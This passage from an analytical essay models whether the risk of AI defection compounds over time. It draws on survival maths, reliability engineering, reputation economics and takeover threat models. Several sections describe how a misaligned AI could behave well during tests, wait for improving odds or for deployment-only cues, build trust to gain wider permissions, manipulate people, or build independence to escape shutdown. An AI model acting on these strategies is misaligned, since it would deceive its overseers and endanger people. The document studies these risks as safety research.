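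Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making cooperation attractive to AIs at low cost. If an AI has a 50% chance of seizing the universe and is risk-neutral, meaning it values twice the resources exactly twice as much, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the one before. In its main example, w dollars have a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), which cannot exceed 1 however rich the AI becomes, so a 50% chance of the universe is worth at most 0.5.

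Suppose the AI believes there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An offer of x dollars is then worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) to it, which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for a very capable system.

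Because utility cannot exceed 1, no payment is large enough once the AI thinks it is more likely to succeed than to be paid. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may reach this point. In the earlier illustration with g = 0.1, the chance of success passes 51% after about 7 years and 90% after about 23. A promise that the AI thought 90% likely to be kept would therefore remain the better option for about 16 years longer than one it thought 51% likely to be kept, but neither would remain better forever.

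An AI can also be too averse to risk. It might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. Outsiders might also offer it money to work for them instead. More basically, a company that failed to give an AI the goals it intended might also fail to give it the intended attitude to risk. Forethought replies that risk aversion is a broad target that developers can reward accurately in training, and that even a rough approximation should make deals possible. That seems plausible, but it is still a proposal, and its value depends on whether the AI keeps the trained attitude when the stakes are real.

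### Dependence on people

An AI needs electricity, working chips and repairs. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everybody in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well, because people run the power plants. A misaligned AI that needs to keep running to achieve its goals therefore has a reason to put off that kind of attack even if nobody is watching it.

This reason would disappear once there was a self-sufficient AI population, as described by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with the robots, factories, mines and power stations they need, that could keep making more copies of itself if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the power grid, manufacture chips and find new raw materials as old sources ran out. In early 2026, Cotra thought that such a population might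 exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

The date when AI could become self-sufficient is very uncertain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates it with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. He argues that robot hands are far less capable than human hands, and that a robot is not economical if it has to go back to the factory every week. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies have strong financial reasons to train AIs on this knowledge, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

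If an AI's dependence on humans kept its chance of success near zero until it became self-sufficient, an AI likely to be removed early would gain little by waiting. At the illustrative removal rate of 0.2 a year, it would have a 14% chance of lasting ten years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting fifty. It might gain more by bargaining or committing some smaller offence. At a removal rate of 0.01 a year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting ten years and a 61% chance of lasting fifty, so waiting could make sense even on Lee's timetable.

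But an AI might not have to wait that long. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep control while people still did essential physical work. They might manipulate or coerce those people into building the infrastructure the AIs lacked. Lee agrees that AIs could in principle run a society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. Existing chips and stocks of fuel and spare parts might last until an AI could build its own chip factory.

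Potapov (2026) uses this dependence to answer Saklakov directly in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*. While an AI relies on people's factories and supply chains, it would lose a lot by fighting them and gain more by cooperating. While cooperating, it could build an industrial base in space, gradually reducing people's power to shut it down. In Saklakov's terms, C and r are high at first, and p falls later. Potapov concludes that an ambitious AI may gain more by cooperating early than by fighting, and may have less reason to fight once it no longer needs Earth.

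The later part of this argument is weaker, because a more independent AI would also lose less by confronting people. With γ = 0.99, reducing the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step lowers the largest loss worth accepting in a confrontation from 48.7r to 8r. The AI would still gain by confronting people if the loss had fallen below 8r by then. Potapov doesn't estimate whether the loss or this limit would fall faster. An AI that wanted Earth's resources for their own sake would also have a reason to fight even if nobody could shut it down.

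## Which risks compound and what quiet years show

Krueger used to illustrate compounding with an imaginary system called SketchyBot. He argued that if running one copy for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. He later corrected himself, because the calculation is right if each month brings a new 5% risk, but if the 5% is uncertainty about whether SketchyBot is dangerous at all, running it longer adds no risk.

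In his correction, there is a 95% chance that SketchyBot is completely safe and a 5% chance that it destroys the world at once. The chance of destruction is then 5% after a day and still 5% after five years, and anyone alive on the second day can conclude that SketchyBot is safe.

Most real estimates fall between these two cases. The table shows four illustrative beliefs that all give a 5% chance of disaster in the first month.

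| Belief that SketchyBot is dangerous | Monthly chance of disaster if it is | Chance in the first month | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

To work out the five-year risk from the first month's 5% risk, we also need to know how much of that 5% is uncertainty about the system and how much is chance.

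### Two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is true, from aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness within a model. Doubt about whether a coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time is epistemic, and tossing the coin can reduce it. Even someone who knows that the coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, and more tosses will not help.

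Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer and aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study. In their example, a structure has an average strength of 50 and carries an average load of 20, and both vary at random. If engineers know the averages and spreads exactly, they can calculate a single chance of failure, about 0.27%. If they have to estimate them from limited data, the chance of failure is itself uncertain. An AI's yearly rate of defection is uncertain in the same way, but far more so, because there are no data from which to estimate it.

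The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) criticises machine-learning researchers for using each term for several different quantities, and notes that what counts as irreducible depends on the class of models in use. An outside observer might treat the date on which an AI defects as random, while someone who could read the AI's internals might be able to predict it. So it would be awkward if compounding depended on which label applied.

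### Independence between periods

Epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also point out. In the third row of the table, SketchyBot has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, it has a 50% chance of causing disaster each month. If the first month passes without disaster, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 5.3%, and the risk in the second month is 2.6% rather than 5%. Multiplying 0.95 by itself sixty times wrongly treats the months as independent.

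Readers who discussed Krueger's example agreed that the 95% figure is valid if each month's chance of failure is independent of what happens in the other months, which is premise 4 of the compounding argument.

Krueger at first thought that compounding required aleatory uncertainty, but one reader offered a counterexample without any. Suppose an AI has exactly the values it should have but goes wrong on certain unusual inputs, which make up 1% of the questions people might ask. (The reader thought 1% far too high and chose it for simplicity.) These inputs are fixed, and a good enough investigator could list them. But since nobody has the list, each new question has a roughly independent 1% chance of being on it. After 100 different questions, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. This risk grows with the number of different questions rather than with time, so repeating a harmless question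 adds nothing to it.

Random risks do not always compound either. Suppose that chance events in training give an AI a 5% probability of being unaligned, and that an unaligned AI defects as soon as somebody switches it on. The risk is 5% after a month and still 5% after a decade, because the AI's alignment is settled only once. The reader who proposed this model added that running more copies of the same AI would not change the figure. But uncertainty about whether the model is right raises the expected risk. If it seems equally likely that the AI has a fresh 5% chance of defecting each month, the five-year risk is the average of 5% and 95%, or about 50%.

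A latent disposition to defect may not show itself early, because the occasion to defect may not arise until people have given the AI more access. Another reader, who maintains computer systems, suggested that most of the risk comes at the start, as it does with new hardware or code. That pattern fits ordinary faults better, since they tend to show up on first use.

The discussion ended in a disagreement about what to estimate. Krueger gives a lot of weight to the possibility that advanced AIs will not be dangerous when first turned on, but will have a roughly constant chance of becoming dangerous each second they run, for instance by breaking out of their restrictions or having a crucial insight. One reader replied that people should then estimate the chance that the AI *ever* becomes dangerous while it runs, because they have much better intuitions about that than about a risk per second.

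Over fifty years, a risk of one in a billion per second accumulates to 79%, while a risk of one in a trillion per second accumulates to 0.16%. Both rates sound negligible despite this difference, which supports the reader's point about intuition.

Krueger still had reasons to want a rate. Many systems might become dangerous eventually but not on any timescale that matters, people may want to run a risky system for a limited time, and if most of the risk lies far in the future, there is time to prepare for it. The probability that a system will ever fail doesn't help with these decisions. It is probably best to estimate the probability of failure over a period people can picture, such as ten years, and convert it into a rate only when a decision needs one.

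### When the rate itself is unknown

Doubt about an AI's rate of defection can take many forms besides "safe" or "dangerous". Let λ (lambda) be the AI's true yearly rate, which is constant but unknown. If beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, small rates are the most credible and larger ones steadily less so, with density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). An AI with rate λ gets through t years without defecting with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all possible values of λ gives

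S = ∫ e^(−λt) (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

*Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains a result from Sozou's 1998 paper on why people and animals value delayed rewards as they do. A promised reward may never arrive, and the person waiting does not know the monthly risk of losing it. If the promise still holds after 80 months, that risk is probably low, so waiting another 20 months should not worry them much.

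If the mean rate is 1% a year, the AI's chance of getting through a century without defecting is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If the rate were known to be exactly 1%, the chance would be 37%. The expected rate falls as quiet years pass. Each quiet year multiplies the weight on a rate λ by e^(−λ), so high rates lose the most weight. After t quiet years the distribution is still exponential, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt), which is 0.5% a year after a century.

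The table compares three illustrative beliefs, all with an average rate of 1% at the start.

| Belief about the yearly rate | Chance of defection within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Expected rate after 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 9.5% | 39.3% | 63.2% | 99.3% | 1% |
| Exponential with mean 1% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.5% |
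| Even odds of 0% and 2% | 9.1% | 31.6% | 43.2% | 50.0% | 0.24% |

Whether a belief about the rate λ is a single value or a spread of values hardly matters over ten years, but it matters a great deal over centuries. Because e^(−λt) is a convex function of λ, the average of several survival probabilities is never lower than the survival probability at the average rate. Compounding only the average rate for a century therefore overstates the risk, unless the rate is known with certainty.

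Under exponential beliefs, defection still becomes almost certain, but its probability takes 9,900 years to reach 99% instead of about 460.

Demographers see the same effect in death rates. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) cites a 1985 paper by Vaupel and Yashin, who showed that if each person's risk of death is constant but some people's risk is higher than others', the death rate of the whole group falls over time. The people at highest risk die first, so the average risk among the survivors is lower. The same survival figures for the group could also result from each person's risk falling.

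The two explanations have different practical consequences for an AI. If the AI becomes safer with age, people gain by keeping it in service. If its defection rate is constant, it is no safer in its hundredth year than in its first, and people have just learned more about it. They lose this knowledge when they replace it with a model whose rate they have no reason to think is the same. Under the exponential beliefs above, one AI kept for a century has a 50% chance of never defecting. If ten AIs with unrelated rates serve ten years each, the chance that none of them defects is 39%. If the successors come from the same training methods and share the first AI's rate, its record also applies to them and the chance is again 50%.

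### A share of belief on zero

In the last row of the table, the chance of defection never exceeds 50%, because half the belief is on a rate of exactly zero. If P is the probability that the rate is zero, the chance of getting through t years is

S = P + (1 − P) × (chance of getting through t years if the rate is not zero).

The second term may shrink to nothing, but S cannot fall below P, however long the period.

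Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this formula to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software. The rules require that no catastrophic failure is expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights. There are perhaps a thousand test flights before certification, far too few to demonstrate such a record. But if careful inspection makes regulators 99% confident that the software has no dangerous faults, the chance of a lifetime without catastrophe is at least 99%, whatever the number of flights.

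Regulators also want some protection in case the software does have faults. Rushby and colleagues suggest that they get it in stages. The test flights have to support confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those six months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger, and so on.

How strongly a failure-free past predicts a failure-free future depends on how often any faults would cause failures, which nobody knows in advance. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, therefore calculate the worst case. If a car's safety software has an even chance of being free of faults, and a fleet runs for a year without failure, the chance of a second year without failure is above 80%, whatever the failure rate of faulty software. The worst case is a moderate failure rate, because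 a high one would probably have caused a failure in the first year and a very low one would add little risk in the second.

For an AI that has been quiet for twenty years, the same calculation gives a worst constant rate of about 4.4% a year. As the forecast period lengthens, the guaranteed chance of quiet falls back towards the original 50%.

This protection depends on how strong the reasons are for believing that the rate is zero. Strigini and Povyakalo have in mind products simple enough for engineers to inspect thoroughly or prove correct, and they accept that even then nobody can be certain. An AI might have a zero rate of defection because it is aligned, or because its only trigger can never occur, but nobody can prove either of a large neural network. A rate that people believe is zero might instead be very low, such as 0.001% a year. That rate would hardly matter over fifty years,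 but over 10,000 years it would reduce the AI's chance of never defecting to about 90%.

### What twenty quiet years are worth

Suppose people are 95% confident that an AI is safe, and give 5% to the possibility that it has a hazard rate of 10% a year. These figures are illustrative. The AI then works for twenty years without defecting. A safe AI would certainly have done so, whereas the dangerous one had a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is dangerous is now

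(0.05 × 0.135)/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.135) = 0.7%.

One might object that quiet years are poor evidence of safety if defection would have killed everybody, because nobody would have survived to look back on any other kind. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions occur, because the worst of them leave no observers. Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this effect is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks, because what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have.

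The AI case supports Thomas's view. The people who switched the AI on were already alive and could have written down their 5% estimate that day. They were more likely to survive the next twenty years if the AI was safe, so their survival is evidence that it is. The objection also does not apply to the many catastrophic defections that would leave survivors to record them.

The weak point in the calculation is the 13.5%, which assumes that a dangerous AI defects at random, regardless of its record. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this assumption matters. In its example, a company thinks there is an even chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and tests it 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times. If misaligned, the assistant writes code with security flaws, a much smaller offence than catastrophic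 defection. If it does so at random in 1% of cases, a clean record on all the tests cuts the probability that it is misaligned from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant would choose how often to misbehave. If it cannot distinguish tests from real use, and gains nothing by writing secure code, its best strategy is to insert a flaw in about one case in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it will introduce about ten flaws in real use. A clean record therefore lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%. If the assistant always knows when it is in a test, it behaves perfectly until the tests are over, and a clean record leaves the probability at 50%.

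Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that usually cannot tell whether it is being tested but sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in real use. If such clues are common enough, it does best to behave well until it sees one. More tests would then make no difference, because no test contains such a clue. A patient AI in service is in much the same position. Years of ordinary work do not contain the opportunity it is waiting for, so they are no better a test of whether it would defect than a thousand exercises it recognises as tests.

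### Patience and the value of a good record

If the dangerous AI in the earlier example would certainly have waited twenty years, it had the same 100% chance of a clean record as a safe one. Bayes' rule then gives (0.05 × 1)/(0.95 + 0.05 × 1), so the probability that the AI is dangerous is still 5%. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety the more patient a dangerous AI would be.

Economists met this problem when studying reputation. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) describes a monopolist that faces a series of possible rivals, who think there is a small chance that it enjoys price wars. An ordinary monopolist loses money in a price war, but it would still fight the early rivals to deter later ones. Since both kinds of firm would fight early on, a rival that sees a fight learns nothing about which kind it faces. In one of the paper's examples, the rivals'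 estimate of that chance starts at 10% and stays there until only four rivals remain. From then on, an ordinary monopolist would sometimes give in because it has less future business to protect, so its behaviour starts to reveal what kind of firm it is.

Like a monopolist with few rivals left to deter, an AI approaching retirement has little to gain by protecting its reputation. Good behaviour at that stage is therefore better evidence that it isn't disposed to defect than good behaviour in its early years, provided that it knows about the retirement and has a real chance to defect.

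The model of waiting with improving odds gives a similar result. With a removal rate of 5% a year and a g of 0.1, an AI with nothing to lose would do best to strike after about 11 years. A quiet record would be no evidence against such an AI after ten years but would rule it out after twelve. In practice, people don't know an AI's odds or what it expects to lose by failing, so they can't say how many quiet years would be enough to rule out a plan to defect.

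People are also unlikely to know how patient a dangerous AI would be. Suppose they split their 5% probability equally between an impulsive AI, which has a 10% chance of defecting each year, and a patient one, which would wait at least twenty years. After twenty quiet years, the total falls to 2.9%, and the patient AI accounts for nearly nine tenths of it. A long quiet period is therefore evidence mainly against the kind of AI that would probably have revealed itself by then.

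Quiet years are still evidence about triggers that an AI's patience would not delay, such as long reflection or a wholly new experience. They suggest that these triggers rarely lead to defection, at least in the kind of work the AI has been doing. Krueger similarly thinks that an absence of visible danger is some evidence of safety in advanced AI, but not strong evidence, because of treacherous turns.

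A good record can also change the risk itself. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust somebody whose motives they do not know. That person can benefit from building a reputation for reliability and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. If people reward an AI's quiet years with wider permissions, they may create the opportunity it was waiting for. In the example with an impulsive AI, twenty quiet years divided the chance that it was dangerous by about seven, but in the earlier illustration of thresholds, somewhat better opportunities multiplied the yearly rate by more than thirty.

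## Rates that fall or rise over time

Most of the AIs considered so far had a constant rate of defection, even where people did not know what it was. A real AI's rate could fall as safety research advances, or rise as AIs become more capable and people stop paying attention. Whether the rate falls, and how quickly, determines whether premise 3 of the compounding argument is true, which is that the yearly chances of defection do not shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

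### When the total is finite

The chance that an AI with the disposition never defects is e^(−H), where H is its cumulative hazard over all future time. This chance is above zero only if H is finite. If the hazard rate falls too slowly, H is still infinite.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rate starts at 1% a year and declines exponentially at 10% a year, so that after t years it is 0.01e^(−0.1t). Over all future time,

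H = ∫ 0.01e^(−0.1t) dt = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1,

and the chance that the AI ever defects is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

A rate of 0.01/(1 + t/10) also starts at 1% a year and at first falls as fast as the exponential rate, but then its decline slows. After a century it is still 0.09% a year, while the exponential rate is below 0.00005%. The cumulative hazard after t years is 0.1 × ln(1 + t/10), which grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so the chance of defection approaches 100%.

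| Illustrative yearly rate | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.01/(1 + t/10) | 6.7% | 16% | 21% | 37% | 100% |
| 0.01e^(−0.1t) | 6.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

In the middle row, the chance of defection approaches 100% very slowly. It passes 50% after about 10,000 years and 99% only after 10²¹ years, far longer than the age of the universe.

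Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a general rule for declines of this type. If the rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t^κ (kappa), the total is finite only if κ is greater than 1. The middle row has κ = 1, so its total is infinite and the chance of defection eventually approaches 100%. With κ = 1.1 and the same starting rate, the chance levels off at 63%. Yet the chance of defection within a century is similar in the two cases, at 21% for κ = 1 and 19% for κ = 1.1, so a century of experience would not be enough to tell the two AIs apart. Whether an AI would *ever* defect therefore depends on assumptions about the distant future that nobody can check, but those assumptions make little difference to the risk over the next fifty years.

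*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies the same condition to anything people might want to last forever, such as electronic data. Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if their product stays above zero, and measures the total risk in "years at risk". This is the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the whole future. If each year's hazard is 60% of the previous year's, the total is 2.5 years. For the exponential decline above, it is ten years, because ten years at a constant 1% also give H = 0.1.

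One of Eubanks's examples shows that a small constant risk can make eventual loss certain even when another risk is declining. Someone stores data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, adds another drive every year, and rebuilds any that fail. The data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year, which becomes less likely as the collection grows. If the drives fail independently, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is also a constant yearly chance of an event that destroys all the drives together, the chance of lasting forever falls to zero.

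An AI's rate might have a similar floor. Adding a constant 0.01% a year to the exponential rate in the table would raise the chance of defection within a century only from 9.5% to 10.4%, but the chance within 10,000 years would be 67%.

### The debate about constant risk

Philosophers and economists use the same arithmetic when they argue about how long humanity will survive. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses "existential security" to mean a state in which the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. This is the exponential example with centuries in place of years.

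Ord thinks such a decline may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Some work, such as building good institutions, lowers the risk in many later centuries, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent. The risk also doesn't have to fall forever if the future has an end. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to 1% over a trillion years.

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the present risk to humanity is high can expect a long future only if they also believe that the dangerous period will be short and the risk afterwards very low. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. It would have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, but only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty.

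Thorstad finds little reason to expect such a steep fall. If new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as one, but Thorstad argues that unity would fall far short of producing the reduction in risk that a long future requires. A country with 5% of the world's people already has a twentieth of humanity to protect, so uniting the world would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to whoever governs.

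The main reply is that nobody should be certain that the risk is constant. At a constant 20% a century, the chance of surviving for a million years would be about 1 in 10⁹⁶⁹, and no evidence about the future could justify being that sure of catastrophe. If there is even a 10% chance that the risk drops almost to zero after two centuries, the chance of surviving that long is about 6%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk falls.

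This reply is right about certainty, but it still leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. Similarly, people who doubt that the rate of defection will stay constant for an AI with the disposition should not conclude that it will almost certainly defect one day, but they need a further reason to think defection unlikely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer such a reason for existential risk in general. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so the best policy is to devote more and more resources to safety. The hazard rate may then rise for a time before falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution. In their illustrative simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years, and humanity has about a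 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The hazard rate adds up to a finite total over all time only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

Stopping technological progress would not help in this model, because the world would keep whatever yearly risk it had at that point and catastrophe would eventually become certain. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

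But their 2024 paper also gives an example in which faster progress is disastrous. Suppose that safety measures divide the risk by (1 + t)² however fast technology advances, while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^0.5. The rate then falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t)^1.5, and the total is finite. If technology speeds up so that it multiplies the risk by (1 + t)^1.5, the rate falls in proportion to only 1/(1 + t)^0.5, and the total is infinite. Faster progress is therefore safe only if it also speeds up protection enough.

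Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model because real societies do not choose the best policy. Each country would prefer others to pay for safety, and elected politicians have reasons to neglect the distant future. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth. The newer version still assumes a planner who chooses well, so it shows that a finite total is possible but not that people will achieve it.

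### State hazard and step hazard

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period by making the world safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, assumes that something like this happens. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which Gan attributes to misalignment.

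The model separates two sources of danger. State hazard is risk that builds up with time spent running a model, because every month gives it more chances to act against its developers. Step hazard is the risk incurred each time developers make a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. If K is the stock of safety knowledge,

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−K).

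Each increase of 0.69 in K halves the rate, and knowledge gained now also protects people from later models.

If a company develops AI more slowly, it takes the same steps but spends more months running each model. Without safety research, going slower would therefore add state hazard and leave the total step hazard unchanged. With safety research, the extra months also increase K. Gan shows that a short pause in development lowers the total risk if

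(knowledge gained per month) × (cumulative hazard still ahead) > current state hazard.

Gan's main scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, or H = 1.39. About three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable. At the start, a month of research adds 0.086 to K and the state hazard is only about 0.002 a month, so each month of pause lowers H by about 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002 = 0.117. From about month 16, a pause raises the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

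Under one policy, the company devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follows its original development path. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of its capacity instead of half. It puts the rest into safety research and gives customers nothing until development is complete, 30 months after the start. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, and falls to 8% even if it is only 69% as productive.

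These figures rest on judgements rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75%, and a 40% chance of catastrophe under a system of outside risk assessments all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses the 40% to calculate how productive safety research is. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25%. Part of the 75% is presumably doubt about whether the models are misaligned at all, and that part would not build up with each month of running them. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that slowed development by a year could increase the risk, by about 5 percentage points in one of Gan's examples.

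The 8% also depends on the danger ending when the most capable AI arrives. Gan assumes this because such an AI, if people still control it, could help align its successors. In an appendix, Gan instead lets the state hazard continue while growing safety knowledge reduces it exponentially. The total is then finite but can still be large. Under the policy above, the state hazard at the end of development is about 2.5% a month. If it then shrank by 6% a month, the rate implied by the policy's assumed productivity and the company's usual spending on safety, it would add about 0.41 to H and raise the chance of catastrophe from 8% to about 39%.

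### What could push the rate down or up

In Gan's formula, the hazard rate falls only while safety knowledge grows quickly enough to outweigh the danger from greater capability. A small difference between the two can greatly change the total risk. Suppose an AI's rate of defection starts at 1% a year, and each year growing capability raises it by 20% while safety work lowers it by 25%. The rate then falls by 5% a year, which gives a total of H = 0.2, or an 18% chance that the AI ever defects. If safety work lowers the rate by only 15%, the rate grows by 5% a year, and the chance of defection within fifty years is 89%.

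The best reason to expect the rate to fall is that safety knowledge accumulates. A method for finding hidden aims in one model may work on the next, and AIs can help with the research and with monitoring other AIs. But methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. If half of the early knowledge became useless by the end of Gan's scenario, research would have to be about 7% more productive than Gan assumes for the policy of learning first to meet its safety limit. Without that loss, the policy would meet the limit even if research were 31% less productive than Gan assumes.

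The rate could rise as AIs become more capable. A more capable AI is more likely to succeed in any given attempt, and even modestly better opportunities can raise the rate sharply, as in the earlier illustration of thresholds. If AIs became self-sufficient, they would also lose one of their main reasons to wait, and the rate might then jump after decades of hardly changing. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about dates shows how hard it would be to predict when.

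People's vigilance might also fade. Monitoring costs money every year, and after twenty years without an incident a manager may struggle to justify the expense. Competition adds to the pressure. In Gan's companion model, three companies racing one another finish developing the most capable AI in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. Again, these numbers follow from the scenario's assumptions.

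Some of these influences reinforce one another. EleutherAI, an AI research group, models AI development as a contest between two kinds of AI labour. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation of AIs, while uncooperative labour makes that oversight harder. Each kind tends to produce successors like itself, but cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative successors by accident, which the group calls leakage. People increasingly need AI help to detect misbehaviour, so if the uncooperative share grows, they have less help to reduce it.

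Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of AI labour, well above the 10% it treats as high risk. Either halving the leakage or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would bring the rate just below 10%. The 25% is a poor guide to the rate of defection, because "uncooperative" also covers many smaller offences and the model treats all misbehaviour as if it spread to successors, which EleutherAI accepts is not true today. The feedback is more informative, because it means that a rate people had been reducing could start to rise if oversight ever fell behind.

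A decline in the recorded rate could also be misleading. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the average rate of failures on tasks can fall because the cases differ, even if no single case becomes safer.

### Replacing the model

Developers can limit the total risk from one model without lowering its rate, by retiring it. Let λ be its yearly rate of defection and δ the removal rate, both constant. After t years, the model is still in service and has not defected with probability e^(−(λ + δ)t). Multiplying this by λ and adding up over all future time gives the chance that it ever defects:

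∫ λe^(−(λ + δ)t) dt = λ/(λ + δ).

With an illustrative λ of 0.1% a year and a δ of 50% a year, the model stays in use for about two years on average, and the chance that it ever defects is 0.001/0.501, or 0.2%.

This is the risk from one model, but developers normally replace a retired model with another. If fifty models with the same disposition follow one another, the chance that at least one defects is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. Together they serve for about a century, and a single model kept that long at 0.1% a year would carry the same risk. Retirement therefore reduces long-run risk only to the extent that successors lack the disposition.

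Suppose each model with the disposition has a 90% chance of passing it to the next model, and the disposition never returns once lost. On average, ten models in the line will have it, and the chance that any of them defects is about 2%, however long the line continues. If the chance of passing it on is 50%, the risk is 0.4%.

Leakage removes this limit. Suppose developers get rid of the disposition half the time, but a model without it has a 1% chance of being followed by one that has it. In the long run, about 2% of the models have the disposition, and the average rate of defection for the line settles near 0.002% a year. That adds only about 0.2% over a century. But the rate never falls further, so its sum over all future time is infinite, as with Eubanks's hard drives.

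Frequent replacement also adds risk each time a new model is introduced. If each introduction added a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk over a century with fifty models would be about 14% instead of 9.5%. Replacing the models twice as often would raise it to about 18%, because there would be twice as many introductions and the successors would be just as disposed to defect.

The formula λ/(λ + δ) also assumes that a higher removal rate leaves the rate of defection unchanged. That is plausible for triggers an AI does not foresee, such as long reflection or a new experience. But an AI that plans to defect, like the one in the earlier example whose odds improve with time, would have reason to act sooner, though at worse odds. It would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successors to share its aims, but then retiring it would not remove the danger.

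## Whether AI agents' measured failure rates fall over time

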